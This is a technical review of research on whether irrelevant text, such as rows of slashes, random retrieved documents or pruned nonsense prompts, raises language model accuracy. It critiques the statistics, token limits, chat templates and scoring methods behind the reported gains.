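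The evaluation of ARM covered seven models and six benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 63.8% to 67.0% on MATH-500 and from 14.4% to 18.9% on AIME 2024. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 10.0% to 23.3%, or four more problems out of 30. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.4% with neither method, 75.0% with slashes and 73.4% with ARM.

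No score fell on any of the six benchmarks, but the researchers chose ARM's settings separately for each model and benchmark, which made a drop unlikely to appear. They listed no settings for cases where performance did not improve. A map of one model's results across different settings shows improvements in only some regions and worse results elsewhere. A fair test would choose the settings using one set of problems and measure accuracy on another.

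Even if the gains are real, they give only limited support to the mechanism. They would show that disturbing the first layer can raise scores, but not that slashes raise scores by disturbing it in this way. Other interventions on activations also affect written reasoning. In *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew out longer reasoning and more self-correction by amplifying a small set of activations in the last few layers and adding the word "wait". The ARM results do not establish that near-zero activations in the first layer are the specific cause.

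A more direct test would keep the slashes in the prompt but set the first layer's activations to the values they have without the slashes. If the activation-shift explanation is right, the gain should disappear.

### Whether the gains exceed chance

On AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model solves a share p of n independent attempts, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

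Five runs of the 30 AIME problems make 150 attempts, so a score near 20% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. A score near 70% on MATH-500, with 2,500 attempts, has a standard error of about 0.9 points. An uplift is the difference between two such scores, so its standard error is √2 times larger, or about 4.6 points on AIME and 1.3 on MATH-500.

By this measure, the largest AIME gain in the table, 5.2 points, is slightly more than one standard error. The three largest gains on MATH-500 are between 1.5 and 1.9 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two.

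The attempts are not independent, however, because each run uses the same problems. Suppose a model always solves three of the 30 AIME problems, solves six of them half the time and never solves the other 21. Its average is 20%, but only its results on the six uncertain problems vary between runs. The standard error of a five-run average is then 1.8 points instead of 3.3, and a gain of 5.2 points is about twice the standard error of the difference.

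This smaller error applies only to those 30 problems. Repeating the runs adds no new problems, so it gives little evidence of how the model would do on another year's examination. With the same mix of problems, the standard error for generalizing to other examinations is about six points per score.

Comparing the two conditions problem by problem removes much of this uncertainty, since a hard problem lowers both scores. The remaining uncertainty comes from how much the effect of the slashes varies between problems, which averages can't show. Brauer and colleagues used a paired test for filler placed after the question. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, a result like the one with counting filler would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times.

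Shi and colleagues give no error bars, and the number of attempts behind their table is unclear. Averaging five single runs on AIME could produce only multiples of two-thirds of a point, which 23.1% and 7.9% are not. *From Noise to Diversity* reports the variation between runs. Across five draws of random vectors, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's AIME 2024 score had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, which gives the average of five a standard error of 2.4.

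The best evidence for a real effect is that all twelve scores rose. If slashes did nothing and each comparison were a coin flip, this would happen about once in 4,096 times. But this holds only if the researchers didn't choose the length of the row by its results. When they compared slashes with question marks, they tried several lengths and reported the best, and they don't explain how they chose the length for the main table. If five lengths all do nothing, the best of them will still beat the true baseline by an average of about 3.8 points on AIME and 1.1 on MATH-500. The average gains in the table are no larger than this, except on MATH-500, where the gain is a fifth of a point larger.

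The baselines also vary within the paper. Without slashes, Llama 3.1 8B scores 41.8%, 35.4% and 43.0% on MATH-500 in different sections, a range of 7.6 points, while its gain in the main table is 0.3 points. The gains of two points or more for the three mathematics models are worth testing with a fixed length and new problems. The other gains on MATH-500 are too small to distinguish from noise.

### Format, memory and the first words of a solution

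Part of any gain could come from repairing a poor baseline. *From Noise to Diversity* placed 10 to 20 random vectors before the prompt and tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model without instruction training, in two formats. With a chat template, which adds the markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation, the vectors raised the model's MATH-500 score from 34.4% to 63.4%. With plain text, they raised it only from 61.4% to 64.4%. Most of the 29-point gain with the chat template was therefore a recovery from the wrong format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that the official chat template sharply lowers the scores of Qwen base models.

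A format problem of that size probably doesn't explain the effect of the slashes, because Shi and colleagues' baselines for the two Qwen mathematics models, 63.9% and 72.3%, are close to the plain-text scores in the other study. A format problem is harder to rule out for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its developers trained it to write long solutions, yet its AIME baseline is 3.2%, far below that of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A limit on output length may have cut off many of its answers. If so, anything that shortens its answers would raise its score.

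Another weakness of MATH-500 as a test of reasoning is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B has probably seen many of the problems in training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), it can complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B can complete only 3.8%. Slashes might make the Qwen model more likely to recall a known solution, which would raise its score without improving its reasoning.

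*From Noise to Diversity* offers a rival to the activation-shift explanation. In its account, unfamiliar vectors make the model less certain about the first few tokens of its reply, so different attempts begin in different ways. Their influence then fades as the reply grows. The share of attention that L added vectors receive is

w = L / (L + n eᵍ)

where n is the number of other tokens and g measures how much more strongly the other tokens attract attention on average. With 20 vectors and g = 0, the share is 17% when there are 100 other tokens and 2% when there are 1,000.

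This account fits the sample replies in which slashes led to a different method. Shi and colleagues also found more varied wording with ARM, and a higher chance that at least one of three attempts was correct. But variety doesn't necessarily make a single attempt more accurate. When the other team added new random vectors after the question for each attempt, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved 36.7% of AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts, up from 20.0%. Its single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same.

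The choice of problems can make such variety look like greater ability. On problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four tries, random vectors raised accuracy per attempt from 5.5% to 17.5%. Any change that helps on some problems and hurts on others will look good on a set chosen because the unchanged model failed. A list of examples in which slashes turned a wrong answer into a right one calls for the same caution. In one of the examples Shi and colleagues print, the supposedly corrected answer is wrong. The model gives the eighth term of 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3, … as 81/215, but it is 243/625.

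### Why immediate answers show no gain

Brauer and colleagues found that filler before the question did not improve performance on their tasks. They report this in one sentence without figures, so the result rules out gains like the 30 points they measured with filler after the equations, but perhaps not a gain of two points. Their models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, also had to answer immediately and are many times larger than those of Shi and colleagues.

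The two findings are therefore compatible, but together they limit what activation shifts can explain. If slashes gave the model better representations of digits and operators, they should also help when it adds two numbers without written working, because the mechanism does not require a long reply. An effect that exists only when models write out solutions fits better with a change in how those solutions begin, or in whether they end with an answer in the required form. Nobody has yet compared the two settings using the same model, problems and row of slashes.

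### Attention sinks

In many models, when no token is relevant to an attention head, the head puts much of its weight on the first token, whose value vector adds little to the result. This makes the first token an attention sink. A long row of identical tokens might provide more sinks and so change how the model distributes its attention.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces how attention sinks form. In Llama 2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has none before it, so it can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. This output causes one or two units in an early feedforward network to add very large values to the token's residual stream, and later layers then attend strongly to that token.

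A long run of one repeated token can trigger the same process. Attention averages the value vectors of earlier tokens, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector. As the run gets longer, the first layer's output at the latest copy becomes almost identical to its output for that token alone at the start of the text. The early units then mark the copies as first tokens too.

Producing sinks this way takes far more repetition than Shi and colleagues used. They inserted at most 70 tokens in their test of length, while Yona and colleagues needed about 450 copies in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Some tokens never produced sinks in Llama 2. The repetition also made the models drift into unrelated text and sometimes reproduce what appeared to be training data.

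Attention sinks may be more useful for explaining losses than gains. *From Noise to Diversity* placed random vectors before the whole prompt, including the marker that opens the text, so the marker was no longer first. Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K fell from 85.8% to an average of 76.3%. This may have happened because the model lost its usual sink, but the paper didn't test this.

A short row of slashes could still act as a weak sink in later layers, since repeated tokens' vectors grow gradually with the number of copies. Shi and colleagues measured low attention on each slash, but they measured it in the first layer, before sinks have formed, so it doesn't rule this out. A patch from Yona and colleagues could be used to check. It holds the responsible unit at its ordinary value for every token except the first, and it changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points. If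 slashes still raised accuracy in a patched model, new sinks could not be the cause.

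## Random documents in question answering with retrieval

Irrelevant text also reaches language models in ordinary use, mainly through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a RAG system, a program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question, and the language model answers with those passages in its prompt. Many retrievers turn the question and every passage into vectors, q and d, and pick the passages with the highest scores:

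score(q, d) = q · d

A high score means that a passage is about a similar subject, but the passage may not contain the answer. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse. A passage about the horse of his first wife, Joséphine, would score highly but wouldn't help answer it.

Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents can make a model's answers more accurate. They sort documents into four kinds. The gold document is the Wikipedia passage that the dataset pairs with the question, and it contains the answer. Relevant documents are other passages that contain the answer. Distracting documents are passages that the retriever scores highly but that lack the answer. Random documents come from anywhere in the collection and have nothing to do with the question.

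### The original result

The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and had answers of at most five tokens. The collection held 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. Cuconasu and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and MPT, with 7 billion parameters each, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion. They stored the models' weights at 4-bit precision to save memory. The prompt told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens from the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none of them contained it. They limited replies to 15 tokens and counted a reply as correct if it contained any accepted answer.

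The main experiment used 10,000 questions. The prompt always included the gold document, either next to the question, in the middle of the other documents, or at the far end, just after the instruction. Distracting documents reduced accuracy sharply. With the gold document next to the question, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 42.8% with one distracting document and to 37.8% with 18. With the gold document in the middle of the 18, accuracy was 18.0%.

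Random documents had mixed effects on accuracy, even with the gold document next to the question. MPT's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random documents. Phi-2's rose from 44.4% to 46.1% with two but fell to 42.6% with eight, and Falcon's fell from 43.3% to 37.0% with eight. Llama 2's dropped to 48.6% with one, recovered as more were added, and reached 58.6% with 14. When the gold document was farthest from the question, 14 random documents lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 35.3%.

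The random documents came before the question in the arrangement that helped, so they, like the slashes, couldn't give the model extra computation on the question.

The often-quoted gain of 35% comes from a more realistic experiment on 2,889 other questions, in which the retriever might miss the answer. With four retrieved passages, Llama 2 answered 18.7% correctly. Placing fifteen random Wikipedia passages before them raised this to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or about 35% of the original score. With BM25, an older retriever that matches words, the same addition raised accuracy from 20.3% to 29.3%. With the first retriever, Reddit posts in place of the random Wikipedia passages gave 27.9%, and strings of random words gave 26.3%.

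### The entropy-collapse hypothesis

Cuconasu and colleagues tentatively explain the gain by the entropy of attention, which measures how widely a position spreads its attention weights w over the tokens:

entropy = −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ

Attention entropy is zero if one token gets all the attention, and reaches its maximum, log n, if n tokens share it equally. Earlier research had linked extremely low entropy, known as entropy collapse, to degenerate output. Cuconasu and colleagues found that entropy was three times higher with random documents than with the gold document alone. Random documents might therefore protect the model from collapse, though the researchers say they can't settle the question.

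The rise in entropy is weak evidence, because adding almost any text would produce some of the rise. The maximum possible entropy is 5.3 for a prompt of 200 tokens and 7.6 for one of 2,000. Distracting documents also lengthen the prompt but lower accuracy, and the paper reports no entropy figures for them. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why adding the first random document lowered Llama 2's accuracy by almost eight points.

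### What happens when the settings change

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and then changed the settings. Under the original conditions, random documents again improved accuracy, from 56.5% to 58.7% for Llama 2 with 14 documents and from 18.1% to 26.8% for MPT with six. MPT's gain could be 5.2 points rather than 8.7, because the paper elsewhere reports 21.7% for the same prompt with only the gold document. In the realistic experiment, 15 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 26.1%.

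For all further tests, they kept the gold document next to the question and added random documents before it.

MPT still improved when run at 16-bit precision instead of 4-bit, from 17.5% to 28.1% with six random documents. Llama 2 fell from 60.9% to 53.6% with 14, and to 41.0% with only four. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that the effect persists at higher precision, but these figures support that only for MPT. In a later 16-bit test, Llama 2 scored 61.0% with 14 documents, so neither test shows a real gain for it. The researchers had switched to different software for running the models but say this made a negligible difference, which leaves the disagreement between the two tests unexplained.

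In tests of newer models with the original prompt and the 15-token limit, adding 14 random documents lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 75.9% to 72.4%, Falcon3 7B from 71.3% to 68.6%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 59.6% to 52.3%. Llama 3 8B, however, rose from 14.6% to 67.9%. With only the gold document, 73.6% of its replies contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", and 98.5% of those replies were wrong. The figures imply that Llama 3 got about half of the remaining questions right, so most of its 53-point gain came from no longer writing placeholders.

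**Chat template and token limit.** The original prompt was plain text, although Llama 2 and Llama 3 were trained for conversation. Mazuryk and colleagues added the chat template and then raised the limit from 15 tokens to 100, with these results in per cent:

| Settings | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, 14 random | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, 15 tokens | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
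| Chat template, 15 tokens | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Chat template, 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |

With the template, the models often began with an introductory phrase and ran out of tokens before answering. Cut-off replies made up 46% of Llama 3's errors with the gold document alone and 74% with 14 random documents. The short limit therefore made random documents look very harmful to Llama 3, but with a limit of 100 tokens they appeared to help slightly.

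Llama 2 still gained 14 points with the longer limit. With the gold document alone, 51.7% of its wrong replies, or 23% of all its replies, contained "NO-RES". A drop in refusals could therefore account for the whole gain.

**Reworded instructions.** One new instruction simply asked the model to extract the answer from the documents, with no five-token limit and no "NO-RES". Another asked for a short answer and told the model to say so if it was unsure. Both used the chat template and the 100-token limit. Accuracy in per cent was:

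| Model | Extract: gold only | Extract: 14 random | Short or unsure: gold only | Short or unsure: 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 77.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| Mistral | 85.7 | 84.4 | 82.5 | 81.8 |
| Falcon3 | 85.7 | 83.2 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

When the prompt simply asked for the answer to be extracted, all five models did slightly worse with 14 random documents. The better settings raised Llama 2's score with the gold document alone by 20 points, far more than random documents had added under the original settings. Random documents still helped only Qwen2.5, by 2.2 points, with the other prompt, which again allows the model to decline to answer.

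Mazuryk and colleagues didn't repeat the realistic experiment with these improved settings, so the 35% figure has been checked only under the original ones. The same problems could well explain it. The four retrieved passages contained an accepted answer for 47.8% of the questions, but Llama 2 answered only 18.7% correctly. The model was instructed to refuse when the passages lacked the answer, even though it could answer 11.2% of questions without any documents in the main experiment. Anything that made it follow that instruction less strictly could raise its score.

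### How the form of a reply changes the score

One question asks where the surname Mora comes from, and the gold document says that "Mora is a Spanish surname". A model chose the right document but replied "The answer can be found in Document", followed by the document's number and the start of its title, where the 15-token limit cut it off. The marking program searched the reply for "Spanish", didn't find it and counted the answer as wrong.

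Another question is whom the Yellow Rose of Texas is named after. The accepted answer is Emily D. West, who was also known as Emily Morgan, according to the gold document. A model replied "Emily Morgan" and then added "NO-RES". This was the right person, but the program accepts only the listed forms of the name. "Emily D. West" followed by the same refusal would have counted as correct.

Errors like these can produce a gain from random documents even if the documents make the model worse at finding answers. As a simple model, suppose that

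score = share of questions the model can answer × share of those answers in an acceptable form

With the gold document alone, a model might be able to answer 80% of the questions but put only 70% of those answers in an acceptable form, for a score of 56%. Adding random documents might reduce the share of questions it can answer to 76% but raise the share of those answers in an acceptable form to 90%. The score would then rise 12 points to 68%, even though the model could answer fewer questions.

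The reason random documents change the form of the replies is less clear. Mazuryk and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models tend to follow the opening instruction less closely as the prompt grows. The instruction to be brief or refuse comes first in these prompts, so 14 documents put well over a thousand words between it and the reply. That distance may weaken the instruction's effect, but the reproduction did not test this directly.

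### NoiserBench

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, argue that several kinds of noise are beneficial. Their benchmark, NoiserBench, defines seven kinds. For six of them, they added the noise to a prompt with the gold document and measured average accuracy over seven datasets, in per cent:

| Noise | What it consists of | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
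| None | Gold document only | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| Illegal sentence | Random words | 89.9 | 88.1 |
| Datatype | Web addresses or code mixed into the text | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Semantic | Off-topic documents | 88.7 | 86.6 |
| Supportive | Documents on the topic without the answer | 85.4 | 83.7 |
| Orthographic | Spelling errors | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| Counterfactual | False answers with invented evidence | 45.6 | 34.0 |

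The seventh kind, prior noise, is a false assumption in the question itself. For example, a question might ask who hosted the 1980 football World Cup, which never took place. Wu and colleagues tested prior noise separately.

They also tested eight models on RGB, a set of 300 questions about recent news. Random words raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 79.7%, but most of the gain came from Llama 2 13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven models gained 2.4 points on average, each answering between two and eleven more questions correctly. Off-topic documents, which the paper classes as beneficial, lowered the eight-model average to 62.3%, and Vicuna 13B fell from 80.3% to 52.0%.

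Llama 2's low baseline suggests a problem with how it replied. The questions are multiple-choice, with one correct option, two false ones and "Uncertain", so random guessing would score 25%. Llama 2 scored 17.0% without any documents and only 29.3% when the answer was in its prompt. It may have chosen "Uncertain" too often or failed to give its choice in the required form. In either case, random words could raise its score without helping it understand the documents.

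Wu and colleagues suggest that noise helps by standardising response formats, making reasoning clearer and increasing confidence in the gold document. But the differences were small when they compared samples of 100 replies per dataset by hand. On average, noise improved the format in 26 cases and worsened it in 23, and it made the reasoning clearer in 37 and less clear in 31. They also report that the gold document attracts the most attention when the other documents contain random words. However, their measure already gives the gold document the maximum score of 1.00 when it is alone, so it can't show that noise increases attention to it.

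These gains have not been checked with tests like those of Mazuryk and colleagues, who cite NoiserBench but didn't rerun it. Wu and colleagues did not vary the chat template, the token limit or the way they read the chosen option from a reply. The small gains in the other seven models could still be real, since all seven improved, but confirming that would take such tests.

### Other evidence on irrelevant text

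Most other experiments find no effect or a loss of accuracy. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) added irrelevant passages to the gold document on Natural Questions and two similar datasets, and found that they had relatively little effect on capable models. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) placed shuffled book passages before science and technology questions. Most models' accuracy barely changed, but GPT-4o-mini's dropped by about 10%, with large variation between runs.

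In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found large losses in accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Four irrelevant abstracts lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 82% to 60% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 74% to 44%. Only Pythia 6.9B, an older model, improved, from 62% to 66% with one abstract. These were base models, so changes in format may have contributed to the losses, but there is also evidence that the added text itself interfered. In about ten attention heads per model, it drew attention away from the question and weakened support for the right answer. When Kukreja and colleagues stopped those heads from attending to the added text at the answer position, the models recovered about half of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

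Irrelevant text can also have a real effect in either direction. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found this in *Memory vs. Context?* using false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London." They asked for the capital and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the stated city and the true capital, so the form of a reply could not affect the result. Pythia 2.8B gave the stated city the higher probability in 29% of cases without filler, and in 93% with 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the statement and the question. With the filler before the statement, the order that helped in *The Power of Noise*, the figure was 41%.

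The same shift would have raised accuracy if the statement had been true and the model's memory wrong. In other models, however, the preference for the stated city fell when there was filler between the statement and the question, by 28 points in Qwen3 4B and 39 points in the base version of Ministral 3B.

### What a fair test must hold fixed

Researchers should use the same question, gold document, instruction and chat template with and without irrelevant text. They should also keep the gold document in the same place relative to the question, because moving it can change accuracy by 20 points. The settings should suit the prompt without irrelevant text, or the comparison will measure how much the added text compensates for a bad prompt. Researchers should fix the number of documents in advance instead of reporting the best of many combinations.

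The token limit must be high enough for replies to finish in both conditions. Scoring the probability of each candidate answer, as Fouilhé and colleagues did, avoids cut-offs and refusals. If the model has to write its answer, researchers should count cut-off, refused and malformed replies separately in each condition. They should also check the remaining replies for correct answers whose wording is not on the answer list, and for long replies that count as correct only because they mention several candidates.

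A matched-compute test of whether the documents' content matters must compare them with other text of the same length, and that text is hard to choose. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models lost accuracy on longer inputs even when the extra tokens were whitespace, or when a mask prevented the models from attending to them. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes masking as a control because it leaves long gaps between positions, which don't occur in training. In its retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96% to 99% with neutral filler visible and 48% to 54% with the same filler masked. Whitespace isn't neutral either. On MMLU, about 4,000 tokens of it lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Random documents could therefore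 look helpful compared with whitespace even if they were slightly worse than no added text, so a fair test needs both baselines.

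## Nonsense prompts found by automated search

Text found by automated search carries information, even when it looks as meaningless as a row of dots. The search keeps whatever text scores well on questions with known answers, so the final string reflects both those answers and how one particular model reacts to specific tokens.

Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) give a mild example in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*. OpenAI's InstructGPT solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems without any instruction, and 81.5% with a fluent 18-word sentence telling it to work step by step. After they cut the sentence to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", the model solved 86.7%.

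### AutoPrompt and RLPrompt

AutoPrompt (Shin and colleagues, 2020) adds a few "trigger" tokens to the input of models such as BERT, which fill in blanks in a text. It chooses these tokens using gradients, which estimate how swapping one token for another would change the model's error. This requires access to the model's internals. According to *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), relying on gradients also makes the search unstable and limits its success in practice.

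In Deng and colleagues' own method, a small network writes a prompt token by token and receives a reward based on how well the language model then performs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts, far too many to try. They tested the method on RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, using 16 labelled examples per class to search for prompts and another 16 per class to choose the final one. The five-token prompts beat handwritten ones on every dataset, and many were gibberish, such as "StaffAreaFocusHardware Advisory" for sorting news articles by topic.

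The reward needs care. If it is simply the probability of the right label, the program may find a prompt that makes the model choose one label for every input. Deng and colleagues therefore used

gap = P(right label) − highest P(any other label)

which is positive only when the model's answer is correct, and gave correct answers extra weight.

### Pruning worked examples

PromptQuine, the main method of Wang and colleagues, uses the same reward but can only delete text. It starts from an ordinary few-shot prompt with one randomly chosen labelled example per class. The search then runs as follows:

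1. The program makes 30 identical copies of the prompt. Each copy has a mask, a row of ones and zeros that records which tokens remain.
2. It draws a fifth of the copies at random and picks the one with the highest score as a parent.
3. It copies the parent and deletes one to four randomly chosen tokens.
4. It tests the new prompt on eight labelled examples per class. The reward for each example is 200 × gap if the model is right and 180 × gap if it is wrong.
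5. After producing 50 new prompts, it keeps the best 30 and discards the previous generation, including any members that scored higher.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has tried 10,000 prompts or the average length has fallen below 15 tokens.

Discarding good parents helps keep the search from getting stuck. When Wang and colleagues accepted only deletions that immediately raised the score, the result depended heavily on the order in which the program tried them. Some deletions raise the score only after other deletions that would lower it on their own.

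At the end, the program takes the top 5% or 10% of the prompts it has tried, measures their accuracy on 200 held-out examples and returns the most accurate one. The examples used for the reward come from the same 200.

One task is to decide whether a sentence about a film is subjective or objective. The prompt's example of an objective sentence was a plot summary about three roadworkers who find the world's biggest nugget. Pruning removed the example's label, "objective", and left the text "Sentence nug a about group three the's nug, instant million thinkView".

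### How much pruning helps

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over five starting prompts. For comparison, it includes Promptbreeder, a search method that rewrites instructions in ordinary language. Here, those instructions come before the same kind of examples.

| Task | Original prompt | Promptbreeder | Pruned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 95.9 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
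| Subjective or objective | 66.7 | 83.6 | 86.5 |
| News topics | 83.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Reviews, five grades | 52.2 | 59.3 | 59.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 61.9 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| Question topics | 57.1 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| Average | 69.6 | 75.8 | 77.5 |

Wang and colleagues ran the method on seven models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, and the average over these six tasks rose by 7.6 to 17.6 points. With four examples per class, pruning raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's average from 72.0% to 81.3%.

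The results were less consistent on GSM8K, where the models wrote out their reasoning. Pruning a prompt with one worked example raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy from 68.0% to 76.4%, but left Qwen2 7B at about 84% and Mistral 7B at about 45%. Llama 3 scored 78.5% with eight complete examples, so pruning may mostly have made up for a weak starting prompt.

The method also doesn't remove the model's sensitivity to wording. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the pruned prompts' accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% depending on the template, which sets details such as whether the prompt says "Premise" or "Evidence". That range is about twice the gain from pruning in the table.

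A test with arbitrary labels shows how a search can put information into a string. For film reviews, Wang and colleagues replaced the labels "terrible" and "great" with unrelated words, such as "Necklace" and "2". With the best of four pruned prompts, which contained neither replacement word, Llama 3 70B Instruct chose the right word for 90.2% of reviews. The four prompts averaged 69.4%, compared with 58.0% before pruning. A reader of the best prompt could not tell which word stood for which opinion. The search, which had access to the labels, presumably found a string that made the model favor the right word.

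### The best of 100 equally good prompts

Any search of this kind also selects for luck. Suppose 100 prompts are equally good, and with each of them the model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. If we test every prompt on 200 questions, the standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 3.2 percentage points.

About seven of the 100 prompts will score 75% or more. On average, the best of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best prompt will score about 78%. This looks like a gain of eight points over the 70% of an ordinary prompt, but the same prompt will score about 70% on new questions.

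The illusory improvement is larger with fewer questions. On 16 questions, the best of the 100 prompts will get about 95% right on average. Real prompts tend to fail on the same hard questions, so their scores differ less than in this example, but a real search also tries far more than 100 prompts.

PromptQuine's last step can compare 500 to 1,000 prompts on 200 examples, so the winner's score on those examples is almost certainly too high. The scores in the table don't have this problem, because Wang and colleagues measured them on separate test sets of 1,800 to 60,000 examples. In their mathematics experiments, accuracy improved slightly less on the test set than on the examples used for selection.

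### Whether nonsense is the cause

The test scores show that particular pruned prompts help particular models, but not that nonsense helps in general. If broken grammar were enough, other ways of deleting words should help too. Wang and colleagues tried two programs that compress prompts without checking the model's answers. LLMLingua removed 30% of the tokens and lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's average from 69.6% to 68.1%. LLMLingua2 removed 71% and lowered it to 55.7%. Searching also worked better than deleting tokens in order of the attention they received or their estimated influence on the answer.

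Much of the gain also seems to come from the search itself. For this model, pruning added 7.9 points, while Promptbreeder's readable prompts added 6.2. Pruned prompts still did better on average for all seven models, by 1.7 to 8.0 points. However, Wang and colleagues had to rebuild Promptbreeder because its code was unavailable. Both programs used the same labelled examples, but they may not have made the same number of attempts.

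Wang and colleagues also compared relevant instructions with two kinds of irrelevant text, using a similar number of candidates for each. They had GPT-4o write 30 instructions for each task, and took 30 random sentences and 32 instructions for unrelated tasks from earlier research. They then chose the candidate of each kind that scored best on held-out examples. With one unpruned prompt for the subjectivity task, the relevant instruction gave 69.3% on the test set, the random sentence 72.9% and the unrelated instruction, which asked the model to write a question about a story, 82.3%. For news topics, the scores in the same order were 86.9%, 87.5% and 85.3%. The researchers picked these single prompts as intriguing examples, so the results show that a relevant instruction isn't always best, but not how often an irrelevant one does better.

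### What the strings contain

Many pruned prompts keep some of the label words. Removing those words lowered accuracy slightly on average, and also removing the cues before them, such as "Sentiment:", lowered it much more. The fragments therefore still show the model that a label follows the input. This fits the earlier finding that examples with wrong labels can help by showing the form of an answer.

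Other researchers have used automated search to find strings that make a model produce a chosen text. These experiments don't measure accuracy on a task, but they show what such strings contain. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for 20-token prompts that would make a model reproduce sentences from sources such as Wikipedia and news sites. For a sentence describing Hennepin Avenue, a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, the successful prompt was mostly nonsense but included "wiki", "hen", "Road" and "Minnesota". The prompts were also more regular than random strings of tokens, as measured by their entropy. Removing a single token cut the success rate to below 20%, and removing the punctuation cut it to below 3%.

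*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) called an unreadable prompt that has the same effect as a readable one an "evil twin". *Evil twins are not that evil* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) tested every token in 208 such prompts for Pythia 6.9B, each ten tokens long, and found that 73% of the prompts could be shortened without changing the model's output. The search had to fill ten positions, so some tokens were probably padding.

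They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Some tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes that left the output unchanged, while others had only a few, often with a similar meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one unreadable prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The last token mattered most and could almost never be replaced, because it usually led naturally into the first word of the output.

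The researchers could also delete 61% of the tokens in natural prompts without changing the model's continuation, and the last token again mattered most. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) also found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that one token, often a punctuation mark, had far more influence than the rest in both natural and optimised prompts. But the optimised prompts used rarer words, and simple classifiers could use the model's activations to tell the two kinds apart. A model can therefore produce similar outputs from an unreadable prompt and a readable one while representing them differently.

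### Transfer between models

Wang and colleagues ran a separate search for each model, so their results don't show whether a prompt pruned for one model helps another. Deng and colleagues had found that gibberish prompts kept much of their effect when used on other models, and Melamed and McCabe reported that evil twins transfer too, but later results are more mixed.

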